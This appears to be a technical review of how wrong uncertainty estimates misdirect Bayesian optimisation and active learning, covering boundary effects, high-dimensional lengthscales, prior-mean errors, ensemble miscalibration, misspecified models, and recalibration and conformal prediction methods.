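A Gaussian process usually has higher variance near the edges of the search space, because an input at the edge has measurements on only one side. With the first section's kernel and noise, the variance is 0.40 at an input with one measurement at distance 1 on each side, and 0.67 at an edge input with a single measurement at distance 1. The effect is larger at corners, which lack measurements in several directions.

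Bånkestad and colleagues call this variance artificially inflated. That seems too strong, because if the Gaussian process is correct, the expected squared error at the edge is 0.67. They argue more convincingly that the variance draws queries to places determined by the shape of the search space, whatever the function looks like.

They measure this with a "selection profile", which requires no objective function. They draw 1,000 random sets of 50 inputs, compute the posterior variance with a fixed kernel, and record how far the highest-scoring candidate is from the nearest face of the cube. They compare these distances with those of uniformly random candidates, because even random points in a high-dimensional cube often lie near its surface. In six dimensions, 47% of the volume is within 0.05 of a face.

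Maximum variance puts its queries at the boundary, especially in the corners. Integrated variance reduction usually puts them just inside it, because a query at the edge covaries with fewer of the inputs where the model must predict. EPIG usually puts them further in, because its score depends most on targets that correlate strongly with the candidate, and an interior candidate can have such targets on all sides. The difference between the last two rules has nearly disappeared by six dimensions. These preferences aren't visible in average scores. EPIG's average score is almost the same at every distance from the boundary, but its highest score, which determines the query, repeatedly falls in the same band of distances.

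UCB also includes the predicted value, so it favours the edges less as data accumulate. Bånkestad and colleagues tested one step of UCB, with a multiplier of 2, on a two-dimensional function that is flat outside one quadrant. With five initial measurements, 48% of the queries fell within 0.05 of the boundary, against about 16% for random choice. The share fell to 40% with ten measurements and 15% with 25. Maximum variance chose a point near the boundary every time, even with 25 measurements.

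One attempt to reduce excess queries at the boundary used a kernel that adds mirror images of the inputs beyond each edge, so that an edge point correlates more strongly with the measurements inside. With maximum-variance acquisition, this kernel removed 7% of the excess in two dimensions, 12% in three, 15% in four and 28% in six. Most of the excess remained, as one would expect, because mirror images add no new measurements.

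### Many dimensions

In many dimensions, short lengthscales make almost the whole space look unexplored. The average squared distance between two random points in a $D$-dimensional unit cube is $D/6$. With a lengthscale of 0.5, two points at that distance have a kernel value of $e^{-D/3}$, which is 0.51 in two dimensions and 0.0003 in 24. Hvarfner and colleagues found that even 5,000 evenly spread points in 24 dimensions were practically independent under this kernel. The surrogate therefore returns to its prior mean and variance a short distance from each measurement.

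*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* notes that many people once believed Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process could handle only about 20 dimensions. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that EI explores too little when the measurements are nearly independent, whereas a popular explanation for the limit was that the optimiser explores too much, sampling high-variance points along the boundary.

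Outcomes here are in units of the signal standard deviation above the prior mean, and the incumbent has outcome $y > 0$. A candidate that has correlation $\rho$ with the incumbent, and none with the other measurements, has mean $\rho y$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. The table gives the scores for candidates at different distances from the incumbent, with $y = 2$ and a UCB multiplier of 2.

| Correlation with incumbent | Mean | Standard deviation | EI | UCB |
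|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.053 | 2.73 |
| 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.081 | 2.83 |
| 0.86 | 1.72 | 0.51 | 0.093 | 2.74 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.14 | 0.047 | 2.26 |

EI is highest at a correlation of about 0.86, where it is 11 times as high as in unexplored territory. With a lengthscale of 0.5, that candidate is only 0.27 from the incumbent, whereas two random points in a 24-dimensional cube are typically about 2 apart. Hvarfner and colleagues' general result is that the chosen correlation satisfies

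$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}} \ge y,$$

which gives at least 0.75 here.

Their proposition covers only EI, but the same set-up gives UCB's choice as $\rho = y/\sqrt{y^2+\beta^2}$. This is 0.71 for a multiplier of 2 and 0.29 for 6.6, so a larger multiplier moves UCB's choice further from the incumbent. Neither rule favours any particular unexplored place, because all such places have the same low mean and the same variance. Too much uncertainty everywhere can therefore keep a search near the incumbent, much as overconfidence does. Hvarfner and colleagues observed this behaviour in a six-dimensional test with a commonly used lengthscale prior. They also show that boundary queries can come from very long lengthscales, which maximum likelihood sometimes assigns to a variable that seems irrelevant.

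Their remedy is to make the prior on the lengthscales grow with $\sqrt{D}$, which keeps typical correlations about the same in any number of dimensions. The most probable lengthscale under this prior is about 0.5 in six dimensions and 16 in 6,392. With this change and a fixed signal variance, ordinary Bayesian optimisation came first or second on all five of their problems with 124 to 6,392 dimensions, and beat methods designed for high dimensions by a wide margin on several of them.

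The reason the change works is less clear. According to *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, a major cause of earlier failures was vanishing gradients from the way optimisers initialise the Gaussian process. If a fit starts from very short lengthscales, nearly all kernel values between different points are close to zero, so a small change in the lengthscales barely affects the likelihood. The paper finds that maximum likelihood lengthscales are enough for state-of-the-art results, and that methods that search locally suit these problems better.

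*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear surrogate. An ordinary linear model ranks uncertainty badly because its variance grows with distance from the centre. The paper proves that expected improvement, or any other rule that increases with both mean and variance, then always queries the boundary. Mapping the inputs onto a sphere makes all points equally far from the centre, and the linear surrogate then matches the best methods on problems with 60 to over 6,000 dimensions.

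A linear model presumably describes these functions poorly, so its success suggests that a search can do well without accurate uncertainty across the whole space. With about as many measurements as dimensions, even a local slope is hard to learn, and the linear model may be good enough for that. But the linear surrogate performed far worse on some of the same problems without the mapping. This is puzzling because, as Doumont and colleagues pointed out in a 2026 talk, the mapping leaves the inputs almost unchanged in high dimensions.

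### A wrong prior mean

The prior mean matters most where there are few data, because the posterior mean returns to it there. If the correct prior mean is 0 and the surrogate uses a constant $m$, the error in the posterior mean at $x_*$ is

$$m\left(1-\mathbf{k}_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{1}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. In the first section's example, with one measurement at $x=0$, the error is $0.20m$ at $x=0.5$ and $0.99m$ at $x=3$. With a fixed kernel, the posterior variance is the same whatever the prior mean, so it gives no warning.

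A prior mean that is too low discourages exploration. If the signal variance is 1 and the incumbent is 2, lowering the prior mean from 0 to −1 reduces the EI of an unexplored candidate by a factor of about 20, and raising it to 1 increases EI by a factor of about 10. The candidate's UCB changes by the same amount as the prior mean. With a multiplier of 2, lowering the mean by 1 therefore has the same effect on UCB as subtracting 0.5 from the standard deviation.

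Rodemann and Augustin varied each part of the prior on 50 artificial test functions with one to seven input variables. They ran each search 40 times, with ten initial measurements and 20 queries per run. For each function, they added up the gaps between the best and worst priors' average results over the 20 queries, then scaled the totals to make functions comparable. The scaled totals for all functions summed to 78 for the parameters of the prior mean, 68 for the type of kernel, 42 for the form of the mean function and 11 for the kernel parameters.

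The small effect of the kernel parameters is surprising, given how much damage a wrong lengthscale can do. The comparison depends on how far one varies each part, although Rodemann and Augustin changed both sets of parameters by the same factors. They also found that a wrong prior mean can speed up a search. This makes sense when the function is easy to optimise, because a prior mean that discourages exploration then saves queries.

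Rodemann and Augustin also extend the GP-UCB analysis to a wrong prior mean. If the resulting error never exceeds the posterior standard deviation, the bound on optimisation regret keeps the same order as for a correct mean. Intuitively, the confidence band then needs only one extra standard deviation on each side. Without that restriction, the bound grows with the total error over the queried points, and they conclude that a wrong mean turns sublinear bounds into linear ones. But the total error need not grow in proportion to the number of queries, since the error shrinks near measurements. The result is also only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the search itself does badly.

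An alternative acquisition function uses a set of prior means and adds a bonus where the highest and lowest resulting posterior means are far apart, so the optimiser also explores places where the choice of prior matters. It found good settings faster than ordinary Bayesian optimisation on a graphene production problem built from 210 experiments, but it can handle only one input variable.

### Failures with a correct surrogate

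A search can also go wrong when the uncertainty is right but the computer miscalculates the score. EI shrinks so quickly as a candidate's mean falls below the incumbent that it can round to zero. If the incumbent is 1.0 and a candidate has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.01, its EI is about $10^{-353}$, while the smallest positive number in standard double precision is about $10^{-324}$. If this happens across a large region, EI and its gradient are both zero there, so a gradient-based search for the highest EI has no direction to follow.

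The usual solution is to compute the logarithm of EI directly, which is about −813 for this candidate. Hvarfner and colleagues do this with LogEI, which Ament and colleagues published in 2023. Taking the logarithm does not change which candidate has the highest score, so it does not correct the errors of an overconfident surrogate. In the two-measurement example, LogEI would still put the next query right beside the better end.

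Random sampling can also distort the score. If the lengthscales are uncertain, the optimiser can average EI over several sets of plausible values drawn at random. With few draws, the estimated averages may put two candidates in the wrong order. Schröder, Klar and colleagues (2026), in *ORTHOBO*, prove that the probability of a wrong ranking is at most $V/(V+\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in EI and $V$ is the variance of its estimate. For A and B, the difference is 0.012. If the estimate's standard deviation is also 0.012, the bound is 50%, and cutting the variance by 90% lowers it to 9%.

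Their method reduces the variance by correcting for unrepresentative draws. Let $q(\theta)$ be the density from which the optimiser draws the surrogate's parameters $\theta$, and let $g(\theta)$ be the gradient of $\log q(\theta)$. The average of $g$ over all possible draws is zero, so a non-zero sample average means the sample is unbalanced, for example because it contains too many long lengthscales. The method estimates how EI varies with $g$ and subtracts the part of EI that this variation explains.

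With 32 draws, this cut the variance of the EI estimate by 94% on a ten-dimensional test function and by 89% on a 16-dimensional one. Schröder and colleagues also scored the same candidates repeatedly with a standard version of LogEI and with the full method. On the ten-dimensional function, the share of repeats that agreed on the top candidate rose from 92.5% with LogEI to 98.8% with the full method, but optimisation regret fell only from 7.14 to 6.96. On the 16-dimensional function, agreement rose by a similar amount and regret fell from 82 to 59. The correction makes the estimate of EI more precise but does not fix a misspecified surrogate, so they suggest combining it with an ensemble of different surrogates.

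## How wrong uncertainty misdirects the choice of training data

In Bayesian optimisation, a badly placed query usually wastes one experiment. In active learning, the labels also determine what the model learns, so badly chosen ones can leave it less accurate than random ones would. Uncertainty estimates can misdirect the choice in four ways. They can reflect noise rather than a lack of knowledge, stay high on examples the model cannot learn, stay low where all members of an ensemble make the same error, or concentrate labels where they make a misspecified model worse elsewhere.

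### Noise mistaken for ignorance

Some rules score candidates by total predictive variance, which includes noise. Suppose a noisy input has a posterior variance of 0.2 and a noise variance of 4, and a quieter one has a posterior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5. The totals are 4.2 and 1.5, so the rule selects the noisy input. Labelling it reduces the posterior variance there from 0.20 to 0.19, whereas labelling the quieter input would have reduced the posterior variance there from 1 to 0.33. The rule keeps choosing the noisy input because the total variance there can never fall below 4.

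*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measures the effect of this mistake on ImageNet-64, a dataset of small photographs, using an oracle that gives each image's exact epistemic uncertainty. With the same number of labels, choosing the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing those with the highest entropy. It also needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach a moderate accuracy, and it consistently beat random selection. Nobody has such an oracle in practice, so these figures show how much perfect estimates would help.

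*Decoupled PFNs* (2026) describes networks that predict the variance of the underlying function separately from the noise. On five real regression datasets, the learner started with 1,024 labels and added another 1,024, one at a time, from a pool of 5,000. Selecting points by the function's variance worked better than selecting them by total variance, which includes the noise. The advantage was smaller on smooth artificial functions with little noise, where the two variances rank candidates similarly.

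The problem can get worse during a run, as epistemic uncertainty falls. *CAAL* (2026), a study of regression on atmospheric data with uneven noise, describes how selection becomes more susceptible to noisy examples in later rounds. To counter this, it favours candidates with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty.

In classification, however, some evidence supports including aleatoric uncertainty (noise) when choosing which points to label. *probly* (2026), which compares many uncertainty methods, found that choosing points by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty. Calibration methods that capture only aleatoric uncertainty performed best. The suggested explanation is that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where a label helps to place the boundary. *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the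 Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) also favours plain uncertainty sampling on tabular data, and this method does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

These results are compatible with the ImageNet result, because *probly* had to estimate epistemic uncertainty and its estimates may have been poor. A score that excludes noise also excludes any bias that the model has wrongly counted as noise.

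### Examples that the model cannot learn

A model can stay uncertain about examples whose labels contain no noise. *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021) studies visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about photographs. Some questions require reading text in the picture or knowing facts about the world, and the models did not learn to answer these however many labelled examples they trained on. The models stayed uncertain about these questions, so acquisition functions based on entropy and Monte Carlo dropout kept selecting them. Rules that favour examples unlike those already labelled also selected these questions, because the models never learned useful representations of them.

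Active learning needed fewer labels than random selection once these outliers were removed from the pool. This shows that the outliers caused the problem, but removing them is hard in practice, because finding out which examples a model fails to learn generally requires their labels. Better uncertainty estimates would not help either, because the models' uncertainty about these questions was justified, even though paying to label them was a waste.

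### Errors that all members of an ensemble share

Wrong uncertainty estimates can lead active learning to request too many labels for noisy points and outliers, and too few for points where the members of an ensemble make the same error. An ensemble's variance measures only how much its members disagree, and further training can make them agree even where they still have too little data to predict well.

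*Object-Flow Machine Learning* (Ozaki, Kaizu and Takahashi, 2026) reports a large gap between variance and error in a simulation of automated laboratories. A laboratory protocol combines operations such as mixing, culture and colony counting, and often only the final result can be measured. The surrogate has one module for each type of operation. Protocols that share an operation use the same module for it, so a measurement from one protocol improves predictions for the others.

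The simulation had 16 protocols with 64 possible inputs each, or 1,024 candidates. Eight protocols started with one measurement and the other eight with none, and the learner then chose 92 more measurements. Ozaki and colleagues repeated this for 16 sets of true functions drawn from a Gaussian process. One surrogate used the same Gaussian process as its prior, so its assumptions were exactly right, but it had to approximate the posterior with random samples. The other was a deep ensemble of five networks.

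When integrated variance reduction chose the queries, the correct surrogate's largest variance and largest error both fell as measurements accumulated. The ensemble's largest variance was small throughout, but its largest error was still at least 0.96 after 100 measurements, which is more than the true outcomes' standard deviation of 0.7. The correct surrogate's 95% intervals contained the true value at 91 to 94.5% of candidates, compared with 7 to 26% for the ensemble's intervals.

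The next table gives the median ratio of the actual error to the stated standard deviation, which should be about 0.67, and the rank correlation between error and standard deviation across candidates.

| Measurements | Ratio, correct surrogate | Ratio, ensemble | Rank correlation, correct surrogate | Rank correlation, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.82 | 9.22 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 9.61 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
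| 100 | 0.70 | 5.56 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

With eight measurements, the ensemble's standard deviations were about 14 times too small, but they ranked candidates by error almost as well as the correct surrogate's did. Variance-based rules depend more on this ranking than on the size of the standard deviations, and the ranking got worse as the ensemble received more data. Even the correct surrogate's standard deviations correlated modestly with error, because variance matches squared error only on average.

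Choosing by variance still beat random selection in the main experiment. Ozaki and colleagues averaged the prediction error over the whole run, on a scale where 1 is the error of always predicting the mean outcome. With the correct surrogate, the average error was 0.48 for integrated variance reduction and 0.66 for random selection, and variance reduction had the lower error on all 16 sets of functions. With the ensemble, the averages were 0.74 and 0.87, and variance reduction had the lower error on 15 of the 16 sets.

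The ensemble's advantage depended on the design of its networks, which also differed in their training settings:

| Networks in the ensemble | Integrated variance reduction | Evenly spread inputs | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 512 units | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 1 hidden layer of 64 units | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 7 hidden layers of 16 units | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 2 hidden layers of 4 units | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

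With the two narrowest designs, choosing by variance was worse on average than choosing at random, and spreading the measurements evenly was best.

### Compounds with an unfamiliar element

Shared errors are especially likely when researchers want to extend a model to a kind of data absent from its training set. In *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) removed every compound containing fluorine from a database of computed material properties and trained models on the rest. They then tested how quickly the models learned about fluorine compounds. They did the same with iron as a control, because earlier work had found that such models predict iron compounds well even when trained without them.

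Their main model was ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a material as a graph of atoms and bonds. Its average error in predicting formation energy was 0.04 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds, 1.09 on fluorine compounds and 0.06 on iron compounds. For the band gap, an electronic property, the error rose from 0.14 to 1.24 electronvolts without fluorine and from 0.16 to 0.17 without iron. (Dale and colleagues also predicted the solubility of small molecules, holding out those that fell outside the main structural cluster.)

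They estimated uncertainty with two kinds of ensemble:

- The random-seed ensemble is a deep ensemble of five networks.
- The loss-landscape ensemble needs only one trained network. Dale and colleagues varied its weights along two directions, kept the versions whose training loss stayed below a threshold, and fitted a normal distribution to each weight across those versions. They then drew new networks from these distributions. (The paper gives both 50 and 500 as the number of draws.)

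For formation energy, the random-seed networks all had similar training losses, and their error bars on fluorine compounds were too small to reach the true values. The loss-landscape ensemble had wider error bars because the threshold let in less accurate networks. These error bars covered the fluorine errors better but were wider than necessary for familiar compounds.

Dale and colleagues then calibrated the uncertainties with two methods, both fitted only to the errors on familiar compounds. One replaces each standard deviation $\sigma$ with $a\sigma + b$. The other uses a small neural network to compute a new uncertainty from the prediction and its original uncertainty.

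Good calibration on familiar compounds did not reliably carry over to held-out ones. When fluorine compounds were held out, the neural network almost eliminated miscalibration for formation energy on familiar compounds, but the linear method did slightly better on the fluorine compounds. For the band gap, the linear method failed on familiar compounds, where errors were not normally distributed, but improved the uncertainties on held-out ones. In other cases, calibration improved on familiar compounds and worsened on held-out ones.

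For the active learning test, Dale and colleagues reserved a fifth of the held-out compounds to measure error. The rest formed the pool of about 870 compounds with fluorine or 650 with iron. They added between 5% and 100% of the pool to the training data, taking the most uncertain compounds first, and compared the retrained model with one that received random compounds. They repeated each experiment five times.

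On fluorine compounds, no uncertainty estimate clearly beat random selection when there were few labels. For formation energy, random selection did as well or better until the model had been trained on 20% of the pool, and the loss-landscape ensemble overtook it only at about 50%. For the band gap, no estimate beat random selection, with or without calibration.

On iron compounds, the uncalibrated and linearly calibrated random-seed ensembles consistently did better than random selection for formation energy, but by less than the variation between repeats. For the band gap, several estimates did better than random selection on average, again with overlapping error bars. Dale and colleagues also tried a committee of a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model. For formation energy, random selection did at least as well as the committee on compounds of both elements, which suggests that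 the problem lies partly in the data and not only in neural networks.

Calibration was unlikely to help here. If $a$ is positive, the linear method cannot change which compounds rank as most uncertain. The neural network can change the ranking, but it learned to do so from compounds the model already predicted well.

Dale and colleagues conclude that calibration cannot repair a poor uncertainty estimate. Their experiments support this for calibration on familiar data, but do not show whether accurate uncertainties for fluorine compounds would have beaten random selection. Redundancy could also explain why selecting by uncertainty did not beat random selection, since even the smallest step added more than 40 fluorine compounds and the most uncertain ones may have been very similar.

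### Labels that make a wrong model worse

A selection rule can also skew the training set so that a misspecified model fits the wrong region. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) uses a simple test case in which the true function is $1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$, the model is a straight line, and the test inputs are spread evenly between −4 and 4.

A straight-line model's posterior variance is largest at the ends of the range, so selecting points by maximum variance would put every label at −4 or 4. This would be ideal if the function were a straight line. Here it is not, and the fitted line, $-7 + 2x$, is exactly right at both ends but 8 too low in the middle. Its average squared error is 34.1, and more labels at the ends would not change that. The best possible straight line has an error of 5.7, which random selection approaches as labels accumulate.

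Tang and colleagues split the error over the test inputs into three terms. With $\hat f$ for the fitted model, $h^*$ for the best function in its class and $f$ for the truth,

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(h^*-f)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f-h^*)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(h^*-f)(\hat f-h^*)].$$

The first term is the misspecification error, which no choice of labels can change. The second is the estimation error, and the third measures whether the two errors point in the same direction. In the example, the terms are 5.7, 28.4 and 0.

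Their theorem bounds the test error using properties of the training data. It assumes a finite class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, outcomes no larger than $M$ in absolute value, and a fitted model that has the lowest training error in its class. Let $C$ be the largest ratio of test density to training density at any input, $B$ the largest gap between $h^*$ and $f$, and $\hat A$ the average of $(\hat f-h^*)(h^*-f)$ over the training inputs. If $\hat A \ge 0$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the test error after $n$ labels is at most

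$$C\left(B^2 + \frac{128M^2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{3n} - \sqrt{3}\,\hat A\right).$$

If $\hat A$ is negative, 224 replaces 128 and 2 replaces $\sqrt{3}$.

Tang and colleagues draw on this bound for two of the three properties that they want in training data:

- *Representative* data resemble the test inputs, which keeps $C$ small. $C$ multiplies the misspecification, so unrepresentative data make a wrong model more costly. When all labels are at the ends, $C$ is infinite and the bound says nothing.
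- *Informative* data have high BALD scores. The bound has no term for this.
- *De-amplifying* data make $\hat A$ large. They come from inputs where $h^*$ lies between the truth and the current prediction, so moving the prediction towards $h^*$ also moves it towards the truth.

The sign of the last property is confusing because a positive product raises the error when averaged over the test inputs but lowers the bound when averaged over the training inputs. Both can be true, since lowering an upper bound need not lower the error itself. For the same reason, the theorem is only weak support for seeking data with this property.

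Their acquisition function, R-IDeA, multiplies a score for each property:

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x)\left(1-\lambda\,\frac{\text{distance to test inputs with } x}{\text{distance to test inputs without } x}\right)\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{|\hat f(x)-g(x)|-\tau}{\kappa}\right).$$

The distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of inputs differ. The function $g$ is a second model, trained to fit the same data while disagreeing with $\hat f$, and is used in place of the unknown $h^*$. The settings $\lambda$ and $\tau$ control the weights of the second and third factors, and $\kappa$ smooths the threshold.

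Tang and colleagues' justification for the third factor has a gap. The product in $\hat A$ can be negative however far $\hat f$ is from $h^*$, whereas they argue that it must be positive if the distance is large enough. For example, if the truth is 0, $h^*$ predicts 1 and $\hat f$ predicts −10, the distance is 11 and the product is −11. In practice the factor favours inputs where two models of the same data disagree, much as query by committee does.

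Tang and colleagues compared R-IDeA with random selection, BALD alone, and a version of R-IDeA without the third factor. They tested three wrong models: the straight line, one that locates two sound sources using the wrong source strengths, and one that predicts a drug's concentration in the blood using two absorption pathways when there is only one. R-IDeA had the lowest error in the main comparison for each. BALD alone did worse than random selection at fitting the straight line. All the methods reached similar errors when the model was a correctly specified quadratic.

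R-IDeA's performance depends heavily on its settings, and Tang and colleagues have no reliable way of choosing them. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it did worse than random selection on the drug problem and on a harder version of the straight-line problem that adds a cubic term. With $\lambda = 1$, it did worse than random selection at locating the sound sources.

It is also unclear why R-IDeA works when it does. In the straight-line test, the third term of the error is zero for any training data, because the best line's errors are uncorrelated with every linear function of the test inputs. Reducing that term through de-amplification therefore cannot explain R-IDeA's advantage there. On the sound and drug problems, R-IDeA chose the least representative data of all the methods and still had the lowest error.

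### Matching the measure to the loss

Models can disagree about a probability without disagreeing about the decision. Suppose half the models in an ensemble give a photograph a 99% probability of showing a cat and the other half give it 60%. For a second photograph, half give 60% and half give 40%. BALD scores the first photograph at 0.14 and the second at 0.02, although every model already classifies the first as a cat.

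Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive a measure of epistemic uncertainty from each loss function. The measure is the loss that the learner would expect to save by finding out the true class probabilities. Log loss gives BALD's measure. Zero-one loss, which counts wrong classifications, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_c p(c\mid x,\theta) - p(\hat c\mid x,\theta)\right],$$

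where $\hat c$ is the likeliest class after averaging the models. This is 0 for the first photograph and 0.10 for the second, so the preference reverses.

Hofman and colleagues tested the measures on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and several sets of medical images, using Monte Carlo dropout and 50 rounds of labelling. Choosing images with the zero-one measure took the fewest labels to reach a given error rate, but the log-loss measure was better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. With a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an image of a house number scored higher than a familiar image 87% of the time under log loss and 78% under zero-one loss. For deciding when to withhold a prediction, total uncertainty generally worked best when it used the same loss as the evaluation.

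Hofman and colleagues did not report a comparison with random selection for active learning, so their results rank the measures but don't show whether any of them is better than choosing at random. They also scored every active learning run by how many inputs it misclassified. A learner that needs accurate probabilities might do better with log loss, since the first photograph's label would then be useful too. But for plain classification, the zero-one measure favours inputs whose predicted class could change, which fits *probly*'s suggestion that the most useful labels lie near the boundary between classes.

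## Correcting the uncertainty estimate

If a surrogate's standard deviations are wrong, we can keep the surrogate and correct them using the gaps between past predictions and outcomes. This needs no extra experiments. Several correction methods come with guarantees, but most of these concern average coverage, which can be right even when the uncertainty is badly wrong at the few candidates that might be the optimum.

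### Online recalibration

With a multiplier of 2, UCB scores each candidate by the surrogate's 97.7% quantile. If outcomes exceed it more than 2.3% of the time, the optimiser should use a higher quantile. Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2024), in *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization*, adjust the level after every query. Let $Q_t(q)$ be the surrogate's $q$-quantile at the query made in step $t$, $p$ the desired coverage and $q_t$ the level that the optimiser uses to achieve it. Then

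$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(p - o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below $Q_t(q_t)$ and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $p = 0.977$, an outcome above the quantile raises the level by $0.977\eta$, and an outcome below it lowers the level by $0.023\eta$.

The guarantee follows from the fact that the level cannot drift far. A level above 1 stands for an infinite quantile, so the next outcome must fall below it and the level comes down. A level below 0 has to rise for the same reason. The level therefore stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. Since its total movement is $\eta$ times the sum of the gaps $p - o_t$,

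$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} o_t - p\right| \le \frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one that results from the optimiser's own choices. After 25 queries, the coverage is within 8 percentage points of the target if $\eta = 1$, but only within 44 points if $\eta = 0.1$.

Large steps give the tightest bound, but they can make the quantiles useless. With a very large $\eta$ and a 90% target, the level soon settles into a cycle in which the quantile is plus infinity nine times and minus infinity once. Coverage is then exactly 90%, but the quantiles contain no information about the function.

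Deshpande and colleagues add a heuristic for short searches. They refit the surrogate once for each past result, leaving that result out, then recalibrate using the predictions for the omitted results. The theorem is about predictions made before each outcome is known, so it does not directly cover this version.

Deshpande and Kuleshov show the correction working in a search for the minimum of the Forrester function, a one-dimensional test function. Three initial measurements all missed the dip that contains the minimum. The ordinary optimiser was overconfident in that region and stayed at a local minimum. The recalibrated optimiser widened its intervals at about the twelfth iteration and then found the dip. The table gives the average lowest value that each method found on this function and two others in the 2024 paper.

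| Function and dimensions | Ordinary | Recalibrated | Ensemble of five Gaussian processes | Transformed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 1 | −0.99 | −4.98 | −3.89 | −6.02 |
| Ackley, 2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Alpine, 10 | 15.5 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 13.5 |

Recalibration beat the ordinary optimiser on all three functions, but on the Forrester function, transforming the outcomes before fitting the surrogate gave the best result in every run. In seven further comparisons, recalibration clearly sped up the search on three functions, slowed it on one with many sharp edges, and made little difference in the rest. It also improved the tuning of an image classifier on one dataset but not on another.

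### Conformal prediction when the optimiser chooses the queries

Conformal prediction builds a set of plausible outcomes from ranks. To test whether $y$ could be the outcome at a new input, one adds the input and $y$ to the data, refits the model and scores how well it fits each point. If the old and new points are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new point has a 10% chance of being among the worst-fitted tenth. The set of $y$ values that keep it out of that tenth therefore contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is a straight line and the function is a curve, although a bad model gives wide sets.

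An optimiser's next query is not exchangeable with its data, because the optimiser picks it for its unusual promise. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, compensate by weighting each past point by how much more likely the optimiser is to query there now than when the data were collected. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish the existing inputs from inputs that the acquisition function favours, and turn its probabilities into weights.
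2. For each candidate, find the outcomes for which the points explained no better than the new one have a total weight above $\alpha$, the accepted rate of misses. These outcomes form the conformal set.
3. Spread a probability of $1-\alpha$ evenly over the set, and divide the remaining $\alpha$ among the other outcomes in proportion to the surrogate's own probabilities.
4. Condition the Gaussian process on each possible outcome, average the results with these probabilities, and compute EI, UCB or another score from the average.

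The fourth step separates out measurement noise, which widens the conformal sets. The weights and the acquisition function depend on each other, so Stanton and colleagues start with equal weights and update the two in turn.

Far from the data, a candidate's own weight can exceed $\alpha$. The prediction set then includes every possible outcome and gives no information about the function. Conformal UCB directs the search towards inputs where the sets are still informative, so it moves away from the data more cautiously than ordinary UCB.

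The weights do not fully restore the guarantee. The theorem requires the existing data to be independent draws from one distribution, but after the first round the optimiser has chosen some of them. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge this and test coverage empirically. On two 20-dimensional functions, the ordinary surrogate's intervals had reasonable coverage on a random part of the training data, but their coverage on the queries varied widely. The conformal sets' coverage stayed close to the target on both. The searches were about equally efficient. On two other functions, where the noise varied but the surrogate assumed it was constant, conformal optimisation found better solutions than two methods designed for varying noise, which had to repeat each measurement.

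Later methods mostly replace the weights with feedback from observed misses, much like online recalibration. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (Kim, Zecchin and colleagues, 2024) uses the resulting sets to correct the distribution of measurements, then removes the noise to get a calibrated belief about the function. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) uses online conformal prediction to keep the rate of safety violations below a chosen limit. *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2026) applies feedback to a search over neural network designs, where the candidates also change because the policy proposing them improves. Feedback does not require exchangeability, but it controls the rate of misses only on average over the queries.

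### Right on average, wrong where it matters

Suppose a surrogate's standard deviations are four times too small at the 5% of inputs around the optimum and 10% too large everywhere else. Its 90% intervals contain the outcome 32% of the time near the optimum and 93% of the time elsewhere. The average is 90%, so the errors would not show up in a coverage check over the whole space. If a candidate near the optimum has a mean one correct standard deviation below the incumbent, the gap is four of the surrogate's standard deviations, and the computed expected improvement is about 47,000 times too small.

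Applying the same correction to every input cannot fix this. For a Gaussian process, the recalibrated quantile at level $q$ is $\mu + \sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$, so recalibrating UCB means choosing its multiplier from the data. Raising the level from 0.977 to 0.9999 raises the multiplier from 2 to 3.7 at every candidate.

The earlier example of a smooth and a rough region shows the limits of this. The surrogate gave both regions a standard deviation of 0.25, when the correct values were 0.1 and 0.4. If the regions are equally large, raising both to 0.31 brings the average coverage of 90% intervals to 90%, with nearly 100% in the smooth region and 80% in the rough one. But as that example showed, no common factor can make EI or UCB rank the rough candidate higher. Changing the shape of both distributions in the same way would not help either, so the correction has to depend on the input.

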